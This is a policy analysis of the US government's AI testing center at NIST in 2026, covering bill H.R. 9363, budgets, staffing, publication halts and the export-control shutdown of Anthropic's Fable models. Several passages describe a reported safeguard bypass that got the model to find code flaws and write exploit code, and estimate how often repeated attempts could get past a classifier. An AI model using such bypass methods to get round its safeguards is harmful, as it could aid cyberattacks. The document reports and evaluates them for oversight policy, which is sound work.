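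An act of Congress could exempt what developers give the center from the Freedom of Information Act, the law on public access to government records, and bar the center from publishing it without the developer's consent. Developers now rely on their agreements and on general law for such protection. A clear statutory rule would be worth having, particularly for a company deciding whether to send an unflattering file.

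*The bar on regulatory use.* No federal, state, local or tribal government could use the information to regulate the company's related activities. Suppose a developer gives the center results from its own tests showing that a new model can take over the controls of a power station. The center could share the results with other agencies to help protect power stations, but BIS apparently couldn't use them as a reason to restrict exports of the model.

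It is less clear whether the bar covers the center's own results. It applies to information "shared with or provided to" the director by a company. A regulator could argue that a score the center measured is the center's information. The company could answer that the center could only get the score by using a model the company had provided. For a tester, this is the most important ambiguity in the bill, because the answer determines whether a bad test result can lead to anything compulsory.

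The 2014 law on NIST's cybersecurity work has a similar bar but preserves existing reporting duties. Lieu's bill does the same. H.R. 9363 has no such exception, and it doesn't address cases where a regulator obtains the same facts independently. A literal reading might let a company protect an embarrassing document from regulators by sending a copy to the center. A court would probably resist that reading, but Congress could rule it out by adding a sentence.

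H.R. 9363 expressly gives the director no regulatory, rulemaking or enforcement authority. The center has none now, so this would change nothing at first. In later disputes, however, nobody could argue that a duty to evaluate models implied a power to demand them. Congress could still grant that power in another law, but opponents could describe H.R. 9363 as a compromise that had already settled the question.

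*Optional publication.* The bill says the director "may" publish the center's evaluations. This formally gives the director the choice, which is a small improvement on having no rule. But the secretary would choose the director, and the director could legally publish nothing. The clause therefore wouldn't have stopped the administration from halting publication in June 2026. The bill does require an annual report to two committees of Congress on the center's budget, goals and staffing gaps, and on new AI capabilities that could affect national security. Congress would learn more than it does now, though not necessarily about any particular model.

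The bill comes closest to giving the center independence by giving its director access to the White House. The director would take part in any interagency process on AI policy that the Executive Office of the President convenes, and could send assessments directly to the National Security Council and the White House science office. This would make it harder for a secretary to keep a finding from the President's advisers.

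But that office consists of the White House and a few attached bodies. Treasury, the NSA and CISA led the work on classified cyber benchmarks under Executive Order 14409, and all three are outside it, so the clause probably wouldn't have given the center a place in that work or a say over the NSA's threshold. In October 2026 Trump also put Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, in charge of coordinating federal AI policy, and Clayton's agency is outside the Executive Office too. For the seat to be reliable, Congress would need to name the processes it cares about.

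The whole section of the bill would expire five years after becoming law. The center could probably go back to using NIST's general powers, as it does now. But the section's protections for companies would also expire, and nothing in the bill preserves them for information that companies have already shared. A developer that sent the center a sensitive file in the fourth year could lose that protection within two years. The bill also authorizes money through fiscal year 2032, but if it became law in December 2026, the section would expire less than three months into that fiscal year.

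### Whether to authorize the center now

Obernolte argued for a statute at a House hearing in early 2026, MeriTalk reported. He said it was "unhealthy" for each new administration to create its own agency, and that the work needed a long-term mission. The argument is strong because the center learns by repeating tests over many years. A statute would also help the center hire people who could earn more elsewhere and don't want their jobs to depend on one secretary's opinion.

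Kratsios agreed at the hearing that Congress should write the center into law. But he wanted it to concentrate on standards, which he said NIST was really good at, while Obernolte stressed evaluating models. H.R. 9363 would partly settle this difference in Obernolte's favor by requiring the center to do evaluations, whereas under S. 3952 the center could more easily become the standards-focused office Kratsios described. Supporters of testing therefore have a reason to want a law soon, as long as it requires evaluations.

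Obernolte also said that the center's evaluations were essential for building a "regulatory toolbox" for agencies that regulate particular industries. This is in tension with his bill's bar on regulatory use, but the two are compatible if regulators borrow the center's methods and run their own tests. The Food and Drug Administration, for example, could adapt one of the center's tests to models that give medical advice. But it would have to get its own access to the models, and it couldn't act on a danger solely because a developer had reported it to the center.

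Some of the reasons to wait are practical. Obernolte told the committee in June that nobody yet knew how much money the center needed, and withdrew his own amendments to authorize more money and remove a limit on specially paid experts. Brian Babin, the committee's chairman, said he supported a higher amount but didn't want to endanger the bill's progress. Congress can fairly easily change the amount later, so uncertainty about it is a weak reason to delay the rest of the law.

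The bar on regulatory use is a better reason, because Congress would be promising companies that regulators can't use some of the best evidence about frontier models before it has decided whether to regulate them. Defenders can reply that companies wouldn't volunteer the evidence without that promise, so regulators wouldn't have it anyway. That reply is persuasive for a developer's private notes but much weaker for the center's own test scores, which Congress could exclude from the bar without exposing anything else.

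Advocates of compulsory testing may also fear that a modest law would use up the political will for a stronger one. Congress could decide it had dealt with frontier AI, and the law's five-year life would give members an excuse to wait until it expired. But the center has gone three years without any statute while people waited for something better. A law with a good definition, a seat in the White House and an annual report would at least give a later Congress something to amend.

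The bill would mostly prevent the center from being abolished, which neither Lutnick nor Trump has attempted. It would have done little about the troubles the center had in 2026. Stronger versions could require the director to publish a summary of every completed test, or allow the director to be dismissed only for stated reasons.

### The bill's status in December 2026

H.R. 9363 had not become law by early December, and it seems not to have reached a vote in the full House. *AI regulation stalls in Congress as House votes on data center costs* (St. George, 2026) reported in mid-September that nobody expected an early vote on AI regulation. H.R. 9363 would not regulate anyone, but it competes with regulatory bills for time in Congress. Obernolte is also working on a larger AI bill that would include the center, so he may have less reason to push the smaller one separately.

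The annual defense bill offers another route. Congress has passed one every year for more than six decades, so members attach measures to it that can't get floor time alone. NIST's AI mandate became law that way in January 2021. By mid-October 2026, the new bill had passed the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization Act*).

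The House used H.R. 8800 to pass at least one measure that matters to AI oversight. The floor amendments listed in the House Republican Cloakroom's *H.R. 8800* include a renewal of the Defense Production Act, which the House adopted by voice vote. Obernolte, a sponsor of H.R. 9363, offered amendments on road-to-rail logistics and pyrotechnic devices for turbojets, but no sponsor of H.R. 9363 seems to have offered its text as an amendment.

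Negotiators from the two chambers could still add H.R. 9363 when they write the final version, as they often do with other bills. If they leave it out and the House and Senate don't pass it separately, it will lapse with this Congress in early January 2027, as its predecessor did two years earlier.

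## Money, staff and political independence

H.R. 9363 would authorize $20 million a year for the center, twice the maximum Congress allowed it for fiscal year 2026. The center would still be small for the amount of work it has. Events in 2026 also showed that the White House could easily replace the center's director and decide what the center published.

### The center's budget, year by year

In March 2024 Congress let NIST spend up to $10 million to set up the institute. It extended the previous year's funding for fiscal year 2025, and for 2026 it again allowed up to $10 million. The center also has a $10 million loan from the Technology Modernization Fund, which helps federal agencies improve their computer systems. The loan is spread over two years, so Transformer puts the center's total funding for 2026 at about $15 million. When the loan runs out, the center will lose a third of that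 unless Congress replaces the money.

The figures for NIST as a whole come from NIST's *Fiscal Year 2027 Congressional Budget Submission* (April 2026) and the House Science Committee's *Unleashing the Golden Age of Science* (2026).

| Fiscal year | The center | All of NIST's AI work | All of NIST |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | About $10 million | $51 million | $1,157 million |
| 2026 | Up to $10 million, plus about $5 million from the loan | $56 million | $1,847 million |
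| 2027 (requested) | $27 million | $73 million | $854 million |

NIST's 2026 funding total included $663 million for one-time projects that members of Congress had picked. The 2025 budget had no such projects, according to Federal Budget IQ, which tracks federal spending. Without them, NIST received $1,184 million in 2026, only about 2 percent more than the year before, and its main research account shrank slightly. The 2027 request is 54 percent below the full 2026 total and 28 percent below the total without those projects, which would still be a severe cut.

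The administration requested an above-inflation increase for only one NIST program, the center. It asked for $16 million on top of a base that NIST puts at $11 million. About $11 million of the increase would pay for rapid tests of American and foreign models. Another $5 million would pay for research and for publishing evaluations, to promote AI that "protects free speech and American values". This makes it unlikely that the administration was trying to underfund the center, at least in the spring of 2026.

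A president's request is a poor guide to what NIST will get. President Biden asked for about $1.5 billion for 2025, and Congress provided about three-quarters of it. Langevin (2024) wrote in *NIST Needs an Independent Foundation* that NIST had received less than the president requested every year since fiscal 2022. For 2026, President Trump proposed cutting NIST's budget by $325 million, but MeriTalk reported that a House panel voted to raise it by nearly $123 million. For 2027, according to a summary by the House Appropriations Committee Democrats, the House bill would give NIST's research account $725 million, which is close to the $729 million Trump requested. Neither figure was law in early December 2026. The government was running on a temporary extension of the 2026 budget, so the center was still waiting for its increase.

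Obernolte, the sponsor of H.R. 9363, thinks the center needs close to $100 million a year. FedScoop's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation* reports that Kratsios, the White House science director, also told lawmakers the center would benefit from more resources. Roll Call reported that in June Obernolte offered an amendment to raise the bill's figure from $20 million, which he called "insufficient", to $100 million, and then withdrew it. Transformer's sources blamed a House rule that stops a bill from exceeding the Appropriations Committee's ceiling, which was $20 million for the center.

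Even if Congress passed H.R. 9363 with the $100 million in it, a separate spending bill would set the center's actual budget, which could again be $10 million.

### Staff, pay and buildings

NIST's budget gives staff numbers for its AI work as a whole but not for the center. The AI program had 93 posts in 2026, up from 81 the year before, and the budget request would add 34 to expand the center. The new posts include five AI research scientists, five evaluation scientists and two specialists in offensive cyber work. No job title mentions biology or chemistry, although the two "physical scientists" could be chemists. The center would therefore probably keep borrowing much of its expertise on weapons.

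The senior technical posts would pay $143,913 or $169,279 a year, which is good for a government job but far less than a frontier developer pays for the same skills. As introduced in the U.S. Congress, H.R. 9363 would let the commerce secretary pay higher salaries to up to 15 technical experts, with the vice president's salary as the limit. Fifteen experts could make a large difference to a small office, but a center with $100 million would soon want more than 15, which explains why Obernolte also tried to remove the cap.

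Hiring takes time even when the money is available. NIST assumed its 34 new posts would be empty for a quarter of the first year, so they would provide the work of about 25 people. Pay and benefits would account for about $5 million of the $16 million increase. Much of the rest would go to research contracts, outside services, communications and equipment.

The Trump administration's drive to shrink the federal workforce in 2025 also reached NIST. Its main research account had 2,675 posts in 2025 and 2,450 in 2026, a fall of 8 percent. The work NIST expected from those staff rose slightly, from the equivalent of 2,218 full-time employees to 2,281. Many of the lost posts were therefore probably vacant already, although the 2026 figure is a plan and the 2025 figure is a count. The AI program grew in both posts and expected work. But the center has lost people, according to ABC News, and a few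 departures can do more damage in an office this small than the totals suggest.

NIST's buildings are in poor condition. Langevin describes black mold and leaking roofs, and cites a 2023 National Academies report that found 63 percent of NIST's research facilities fell short of the Commerce Department's own standard. Staff told the National Academies that they lost working time because of unreliable electricity and unsuitable temperature and humidity. Congress provided $128 million for maintenance and major repairs in 2026, and the administration wants to cut this to $88 million.

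This matters a great deal for a laboratory that measures tiny lengths or weights, but less for the center, which runs most of its tests on computers it doesn't own. It tested DeepSeek V4 Pro on rented chips, for example. The bigger risk to the center is competition for money inside NIST. The 2027 request would expand the center while cutting NIST's biotechnology program by 35 percent, and that program employs scientists who could help design tests of biological risk. Staff in NIST's other laboratories might also come to resent the one program that is growing.

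### Burns, Fall and Raman

In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former researcher at Anthropic and OpenAI, to direct the center, then replaced him within days. Transformer reports that the White House intervened and removed him four days into the job. Mitchell (2026) writes in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* that he was still completing new-employee paperwork when the department picked someone else. A Commerce official thanked Burns and said only that the department had decided to move in a different direction.

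At the time, Anthropic was in a dispute with the administration because it had refused to let the Pentagon use its models without restrictions. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had declared the company a "supply chain risk". Transformer attributes the removal partly to the administration's hostility toward Anthropic. The administration also had a legitimate reason to hesitate, because Burns would have overseen tests of his recent employer and its main rival. But governments usually handle such conflicts by recusing the official from certain decisions, and anyone good enough to run the center may well have worked for a frontier developer.

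His replacement, Chris Fall, had run the Energy Department's Office of Science in Trump's first term. He had also worked on defense programs at the White House science office and served as acting chief scientist at the Office of Naval Research, according to Johnson's *Director of Commerce AI standards office out after three months*. Fall resigned in July. The Commerce Department gave Johnson no details, but an official said the appointment had always been temporary, according to Axios' *Scoop*. In April, the department had announced Fall's selection as "the next Director" without calling the appointment temporary.

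Arvind Raman then became the center's acting director. He had been sworn in as director of NIST only on June 30 and was still learning to run an agency with more than 2,500 posts. The Commerce Department expected to name a permanent director for the center within weeks, but more than four months later it still hadn't.

An acting head can keep the tests going, but will find it harder to promise how the center will treat a developer's secrets next year or to persuade a researcher to leave a well-paid job. Raman has one advantage that Burns and Fall lacked, because he is also the Senate-confirmed director of NIST and would keep that job if he stopped leading the center.

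### The June halt on publishing

A week after Trump signed Executive Order 14409, the Wall Street Journal reported that administration officials, including National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, had told the center to stop publishing its assessments of models. The story, which Gizmodo summarizes in *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, relied on unnamed sources. The officials described the step as a pause while the government put the executive order into effect. The center could continue testing models and working with other agencies.

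The Journal connected the pause to fears that people could use advanced models for cyberattacks or to develop biological weapons. Those fears are a good reason to withhold a detailed account of how an unreleased model broke into a network, but a weaker reason to stop all assessments, because the center can report how capable a model is without including the dangerous details. Some officials also believed the order was giving a new group work that the center already did, which suggests the pause was partly about who would control testing.

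Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, wrote to Cairncross and Kratsios on June 26 asking the administration to let the center publish as much as possible. He argued that open findings help other researchers and that the center's reports had warned businesses about security flaws in Chinese models. He sent a copy to Commerce Secretary Lutnick, who around April had invited both men to co-manage the center, as Reuters later relayed. Cairncross may therefore have been acting as one of the center's managers when he helped stop its reports.

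The halt seems to have been shorter or narrower than it first sounded. The center's report on GLM-5.2 appeared by mid-July, followed by others on Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3. In November ABC News still wrote that the center had stopped publishing its research. That is too sweeping, though it fits the lack of reports on new American models. But the center's last pre-deployment report on an American model came out in 2024, long before the halt. Judging from the public record, the loss was a few weeks of reports, mostly on Chinese models. Nobody outside the government can tell whether the center had been about to publish something more important.

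The halt is stronger evidence about control, because officials outside NIST stopped a scientific office from publishing without changing a law or explaining themselves in public. They also undercut the administration's own budget request. In April, NIST had told Congress that it would judge the center's expansion by the number of reports it published on frontier models, with a target of eight in 2027, or four without the extra money. Under a full halt, the center would score zero on that measure even if it ran many good tests.

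These accounts contain no claim that anyone changed a finding. Critics worry that this could happen now that the center's staff informally report to a White House office, and that officials might mute results to please the technology industry. Others told ABC News that being closer to the president could bring the center more attention and perhaps more money. The White House science office can't provide much money itself, since its budget is $8 million, less than the center's. But Kratsios could argue for the center when the president's staff draw up the next budget request.

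### What another host would have prevented

*The removal of Burns.* A president can usually remove a testing chief from Energy, Defense or Homeland Security as easily as from Commerce. An independent commission whose members serve fixed terms would have offered more protection, although the Supreme Court has weakened that protection in recent years. A fixed term also wouldn't have helped Burns if he hadn't yet started the job.

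If Fall really was a temporary choice, housing the center in NIST made no difference to Fall's departure or the vacancy. Congress could require Senate confirmation for the center's director, which would give the director more standing but could also leave the post empty for longer.

Despite the halt on publishing, NIST is probably the best of the existing hosts for publishing, because its staff and customers expect it to publish. The NSA would have published less to begin with, and Energy's weapons laboratories have strong habits of secrecy. A legal duty to publish, which Congress could impose on NIST, would protect publishing better than moving the testing to another agency.

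Housing the testing in the Energy Department could have eased the shortage of money, since the department has a far larger budget and its own computers. But Congress would have to let the department move money to AI testing, its managers would have their own priorities, and a small civilian office could lose out to nuclear weapons programs as easily as it now loses out to other programs at NIST.

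The administration cut staff across the government in 2025, so most other host agencies would have been exposed too. Moving the center out of NIST would have spared it the agency's leaking roofs, but these were never the center's main problem.

### The British comparison

Britain's AI Security Institute offers a way to separate legal power from everything else, because it can't compel developers either. It has much more money. Transformer reports that it has almost six times the center's funding, while ABC News describes the center's budget as about one-eighth of the British one. The two figures are compatible, because Transformer counts the loan and ABC News doesn't:

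- 6 × $15 million = $90 million
- 8 × $10 million = $80 million

The British institute therefore spends about $80 million to $90 million a year. The $27 million requested for the center would be about a third of that, and the $20 million in H.R. 9363 about a quarter. Obernolte's $100 million would give the center slightly more than the institute spends.

The British institute has just under six times the center's money and just over three times its staff, so it has a little less than twice as much per employee. If the loan is excluded, the British advantage per employee could be as high as 2.7 to 1. Besides salaries, this money can pay for computing and outside researchers. A long simulated attack uses a lot of computing, and testers need to run it many times before they can trust the result.

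The institute has close ties to the security services, as well as a link to the prime minister through Jade Leung, its chief technology officer. In September 2025 a former chief AI officer at GCHQ, the British equivalent of the NSA, became the institute's interim director. The institute also works with the National Cyber Security Centre, part of GCHQ, so it can easily tell the people who protect British networks when it finds that a model can exploit a certain kind of flaw. The US center has had a smaller part in such work since Executive Order 14409.

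The clearest difference in results is in the 2026 system cards, the documents that developers publish about a model's abilities and tests, which credit the British institute with finding multiple vulnerabilities and the center with none. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the center has fewer staff and could have found none by chance. If the British testers had six findings, for example, the same rate per employee would give the center at most two on average. If the findings were independent of one another, the center would then have none at least 13 percent of the time (*e*⁻² ≈ 0.135). The center also found flaws in ChatGPT Agent in 2025, which shows that it could make such discoveries.

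The British institute has no more legal power over developers than the center, so legal power can't explain why it is better funded, better connected and more visible. The comparison suggests that a government can improve testing somewhat by spending more and listening to its testers, without waiting for a law that compels companies to cooperate.

Testers' closeness to political leaders also seems to work differently in the two countries. In Britain, a senior tester advises the prime minister, which gives the testers a clear way to influence the government. In the United States, White House officials took part in managing the center, and one of them helped stop its publications. It is not clear that this arrangement gives the testers any influence over the White House.

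Two cases can't show how much of the difference comes from money and how much from access. Money and access may also share a cause, since a prime minister who cares about AI risk is likely to provide both. British governments usually control a majority in Parliament, so they can fund an office without the long negotiations between the president and both chambers of Congress that the center depends on. Britain also has less reason to worry about embarrassing its own industry, because most of the leading models it tests come from American companies. The center's unpublished work could include findings as good as any in the system cards.

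## How test results reach decisions, and the model withdrawals of June 2026

If the center finds a model dangerous, someone with powers the center lacks has to hold it back. In June 2026 the Commerce Department applied export controls to two Anthropic models, and the company withdrew them within hours. This is the best-documented case of the government stopping a frontier model, although the center's role is unclear.

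### Who can stop a release

A developer can always postpone its own model. If it refuses, the government has to adapt a law written for another purpose, because as of December 2026 Congress had passed no statute for blocking AI models. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* compares the export and sanctions powers and finds that none clearly fits.

| Who | Legal basis | What it could do | Main limit |
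|---|---|---|---|
| BIS | Export Control Reform Act of 2018 | Require a license before foreigners get a model | Using a model remotely may not be an export |
| Treasury | International Emergency Economic Powers Act | Forbid dealings with certain foreigners, including some cloud services | Exempts "informational materials" |
| Commerce | Executive Order 13873, on threats to information technology | Restrict technology deals with foreign adversaries | Meant for imports |
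| Defense Department | Supply chain risk rules | Shut a company out of defense work | Doesn't stop sales to the public |
| FTC | Consumer protection law | Sue a developer that misled its customers | Doesn't cover a danger that the developer described honestly |

The first three powers are about foreigners, though a model that helps people break into banks is just as dangerous in American hands.

BIS has the fastest of these tools, the "is informed" letter, which privately notifies a company that it now needs a license to export something. The letter takes effect at once, without public comment. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) notes that BIS had already used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, told a House committee in July that the letters don't need formal sign-off from the State, Defense and Energy departments, which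 review ordinary license applications (S&P Global, 2026).

### From launch to shutdown in four days

On June 9, Anthropic released one model in two versions. Fable 5, for the general public, had strong safeguards against use in cyberattacks. Mythos 5 had fewer, and Anthropic gave it only to selected partners for defensive work, according to the company's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). In Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), a source close to Anthropic says the company notified the government of the launch several times and the government did not object.

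Two days later Andy Jassy, the head of Amazon, told White House officials that Amazon's researchers had found a way around Fable's safeguards. Amazon is a large investor in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, so the warning carried weight. In *Inside the whirlwind 24 hours*, Cai and Haslett (2026) report for Politico that Amazon was answering an administration request for feedback. At least five other companies also called officials that evening or the next morning.

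On Friday, June 12, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, White House Chief of Staff Susie Wiles and others met to discuss the model. Officials consulted the NSA about Amazon's findings and believed they had proof. They then held three calls with Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and urged the company to withdraw the model voluntarily. Amodei argued that the bypass was narrow and that the officials had misunderstood it.

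The two sides describe the day differently. Politico, as quoted by IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reported that one official called export controls a "last resort" after hours of pleading. An Anthropic source told Axios that the government called at 1 p.m., gave the company 90 minutes to take the models down, and provided no details of the threat.

The letter, signed by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, arrived at 5:21 p.m. It required Anthropic to get a license before providing either model to any foreign national anywhere in the world, including its own foreign employees in the United States. Violations would bring "prompt criminal and civil penalties", according to the Miami Herald. Americans could still legally use both models, but Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched the models off for everyone. Fable was offline by about 10 p.m.

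This effect seems to have been intended. According to a U.S. official cited in Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026), Amodei called Lutnick that night after realizing that the letter meant taking the models offline, and Lutnick replied that this was the goal.

### How dangerous was the bypass?

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes the technique as essentially asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. Fable found several flaws this way and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them.

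Anthropic then gave the same tasks to other models. Three less capable ones, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws. Every model Anthropic tried, even its own small Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. Anthropic showed Amazon's report to Katie Moussouris, a security executive, who said the researchers had asked only what ordinary defenders would ask. More than 80 security executives and experts signed an open letter to Lutnick and Cairncross that weekend, and experts told the administration that other leading models had the same problem.

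The administration's defenders saw a much graver risk. Rozenshtein reports that David Sacks, formerly the White House's lead AI adviser, wrote that the bypass made a cyber weapon operable. The Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #75* made a better argument for intervention. Anthropic itself had decided that the model was too dangerous for general release without its safeguards, so if users could easily bypass them, releasing Fable might be dangerous too.

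Anthropic's comparison is good evidence that the tasks in Amazon's report gave an attacker nothing new. It doesn't show what a patient attacker could have done with the same bypass on harder tasks, where Fable is much better than older models. A tester could check this by testing whether the bypass unlocks attacks that only a model of this class can carry out. The center has the staff and practice networks for such a test. If it ran one, no one in the government has published the result.

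### What the center contributed

According to Transformer, the center appears to have tested the model days before the shutdown, and Chris Fall, then its director, was briefed on the model's abilities. Anthropic says the US government and the British institute helped test Fable's safeguards in the weeks before launch. None of the testers found a universal jailbreak. The center's conclusions aren't public. Officials had told it that same week to stop publishing assessments.

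Transformer concluded that the center was "only peripherally involved" in the decision. Cai and Haslett name Kessler and several White House aides among the officials on the calls, but not Fall, who held technical meetings with Anthropic the following Monday. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) points out that Bessent, whom Amazon contacted with its concerns, doesn't directly oversee AI testing.

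Kessler gave a different impression in July, when he told the House committee that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's evaluation of the risks. When members asked whether BIS had done its own analysis, he said that was the center's job.

These accounts are hard to reconcile. If the center had found before launch that Fable was too dangerous, someone in the government should have objected before June 9. If it had found the model acceptable, it is odd that Kessler cited its work. The center might have tested the bypass after Amazon's warning, since a U.S. official says the government ran its own tests once the problem emerged. But Amazon raised its concerns on Thursday and the letter went out late on Friday afternoon, so there was very little time to test before the decision.

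The bypass may also have been only part of the reason. Gizmodo's *The White House Was Reportedly Ready to Go After Claude Mythos*, which summarizes a Washington Post report, traces the conflict to Anthropic's announcement on June 2 that it had given 150 more organizations access to an earlier Mythos model. Anthropic was also still fighting the Defense Department in court over its designation as a supply chain risk, and testing by the center would not have settled either dispute.

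### How the models came back

Anthropic sent engineers to Washington to show that it had dealt with the problem. The center and the NSA said the changes weren't good enough, according to the official who spoke to Axios, and Anthropic made more.

The main fix was a new classifier, which Anthropic says stops the technique in Amazon's report more than 99 percent of the time. Whether this is enough depends on what happens in the remaining cases. If the classifier stopped exactly 99 percent of attempts, and each attempt were independent, an attacker who tried 100 times would get through at least once with probability

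1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63.

Anthropic says the few answers that get through aren't detailed enough to help an attacker, and its monitoring would have more chances to detect repeated attempts. But the classifier also blocks more harmless programming requests than before.

Anthropic also says that the center's researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". This is the company's paraphrase, and the center hasn't published its own account. If the paraphrase is accurate, the government's testers thought highly of the same safeguards whose failure had led the government to shut the model down. Safeguards can be very strong in general and still have a weakness that needs fixing, but the testers' assessment suggests that the center would have recommended something milder than a worldwide shutdown.

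On June 26, Lutnick allowed Anthropic to provide Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners", as Fortune (2026) reported, and exempted the company's foreign employees from the controls on that model. He lifted the remaining controls on June 30, and Fable returned on July 1. Transformer reports that Bessent and Wiles had pressed the Commerce Department to work with Anthropic to restore access.

Lutnick's letter lifting the controls listed commitments Anthropic had made, including proactive work on security problems, according to DW. Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, staff to work beside the government's testers, and computing power for joint research. These are among the things the center needs most from a developer. Anthropic was not legally required to offer them, but it did so after Commerce had kept the company's best product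 off the market for almost three weeks.

### Whether Commerce had the power

When a customer in Toronto asks Fable a question, the model's weights stay on the company's computers and only an answer crosses the border. BIS said in three opinions between 2009 and 2014 that using software remotely in this way isn't an export, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). In January 2026 the House passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which would have been unnecessary if BIS already had that power.

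Lutnick's letter also cited a rule about military intelligence users in particular countries, such as China and Russia, but restricted foreigners from every country.

The government had two reasonable replies. A model's answer could itself be controlled technology if it contains information needed to build a cyberattack tool. A foreign laboratory could also send the model a huge number of questions and train a copy on the answers, which would come close to exporting the model. Rozenshtein, writing before the letter became public, thought the legal framework was at least plausible. Harvard Law Review, writing after Bloomberg had published the letter, objected that it controlled the models themselves and didn't mention particular answers. BIS had also said in 2016 that a technology doesn't count as released merely because someone could access it.

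The objections seem stronger. Export law could probably support a control on the weights, but that wouldn't have taken Fable away from ordinary users. Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued on June 23 to overturn the letter. Commerce lifted the controls a week later, apparently before any court had ruled. The next company to receive such a letter may fight it, and the government could lose even if the center had found a real danger.

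### The limited release of GPT-5.6

On June 26, the day Lutnick partly relaxed the controls on Mythos, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners, whose names it had shared with the government. The company said it had planned a general launch but was limiting the release at the government's request. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* quotes Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, calling this "bad news". Daily technical talks followed, and on July 8 Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad launch.

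No agency is known to have issued an order. The government doesn't seem to have published any finding about GPT-5.6 that would explain the request. Transformer describes the center's part in this decision as peripheral too. The government had just taken the best models of OpenAI's main competitor off the market, which may have been reason enough for OpenAI to agree.

### The framework of August 2026

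Both episodes came before the voluntary framework under Executive Order 14409, which the agencies finished by their August 1 deadline. Two days later, a White House official confirmed this but gave no details of how the government would measure models' hacking abilities or report the results, according to *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says* (Rozen, 2026). The White House invited companies to a meeting on August 4. People familiar with the plans told Semafor that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta had not seen the details beforehand. Semafor expected the framework to resemble the evaluations already under way. The center would reportedly have a "crucial" role, but nobody has said publicly what it is.

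The administration has refused to publish the document. The Protect Democracy Project, a nonprofit, sued under the Freedom of Information Act for records about it and reached an agreement with the government in September. The Office of the National Cyber Director then declined to hand over the key documents, according to The Information's November article *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. No public version seems to have appeared by early December.

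Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, asks which models the framework covers, who has been allowed to read it, and whether it stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments. The last question matters a great deal to the British institute. Before the framework was finished, the Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) noted that nobody knew what would happen if the 30-day testing period ended while the government and the developer still disagreed. The developer could formally release the model anyway, but few would risk doing so after the June withdrawals.

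There is a case for hiding the test questions and perhaps the threshold, but no comparable reason to hide who decides, how long the decision may take or how a company can object. A small developer that wasn't at the August meeting can't learn what it would be agreeing to.

### Is this licensing?

Critics from different political camps call the arrangement de facto licensing, meaning a formally voluntary review that developers can't in practice refuse. *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank on the right, complains that nobody, including the administration, knows the requirements for getting licensed. The left-leaning Center for American Progress worries more about favoritism. Under secret rules, a president could give an allied group early access to a powerful model, or hold up a company while its competitor went ahead. (The same critic, Conner,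 wrote both the Center's article and the list of open questions.) R Street, which favors free markets, asks whether the government now has a kill switch to use whenever somebody reports a vulnerability.

The administration can't answer the critics by citing the executive order's disclaimer of compulsory licensing, because Commerce's power over Fable came from export law, which the disclaimer doesn't cover.

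Fable is an awkward example of licensing, because a licensed product needs permission before it goes on sale and Anthropic launched Fable without any. Its later withdrawal was closer to an emergency recall. An administration official said at the time that no other model posed a comparable threat.

Later events give the critics better evidence. The same official said that any model at or above the level of Mythos must go through the administration. *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, from Enterprise AI World, reports that Lutnick wrote that his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable. OpenAI then waited for approval without any legal order. Kessler told Congress that BIS had "tools at our disposal" to limit the spread of models whose developers didn't follow the voluntary path.

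By July, at least two companies were releasing their best models with the government's approval, and officials were openly describing the penalty for releasing models without it. "De facto licensing" is a fair description of those weeks. It's harder to say whether the arrangement became permanent, because the framework that would show this is secret.

Other critics think the order didn't go far enough. Olaizola Rosenblat's *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* (Just Security, 2026) argues that it contained the parts of a workable system but failed to make them mandatory. She was writing a week before the shutdown, and the events support her only partly. Anthropic had already cooperated with government testing before the launch, so a duty to submit Fable would have changed little. The government had access to the model but no procedure for deciding what to do about it. A compulsory system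 would have helped if it had also set a deadline for the government to object and required it to give reasons. The government might then have raised its concerns before June 9, and a delay at that stage would have disrupted far fewer people.

There is more agreement on this point than the argument about licensing suggests. Anthropic itself wants the government to be able to block unsafe releases through a process set out in law. Rozenshtein wants Congress to set standards and a defined procedure, and the Center for American Progress would allow temporary restrictions if courts could review them. *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) adds that the government lacks proportionate remedies. For Fable, a milder remedy might have been an order to block the reported technique within a few days while the model stayed available. Kessler, however, expected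 more rules for frontier releases but told the committee that he didn't think more regulation "equates to more national security".

### Did the separation protect the center?

Supporters of the NIST design hoped that companies would trust a tester that couldn't punish them. In June, Anthropic kept working with the center, cited the center's good opinion and promised it more access. This is weak evidence of trust, because Anthropic may have acted out of fear.

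After June, it was also easier to believe that a poor test result at the center could lead to an export control, because Kessler named the center as the place where the government assesses risks. As far as outsiders can tell, this case began with Amazon's warning, but other developers would still have good reason to limit what they volunteer.

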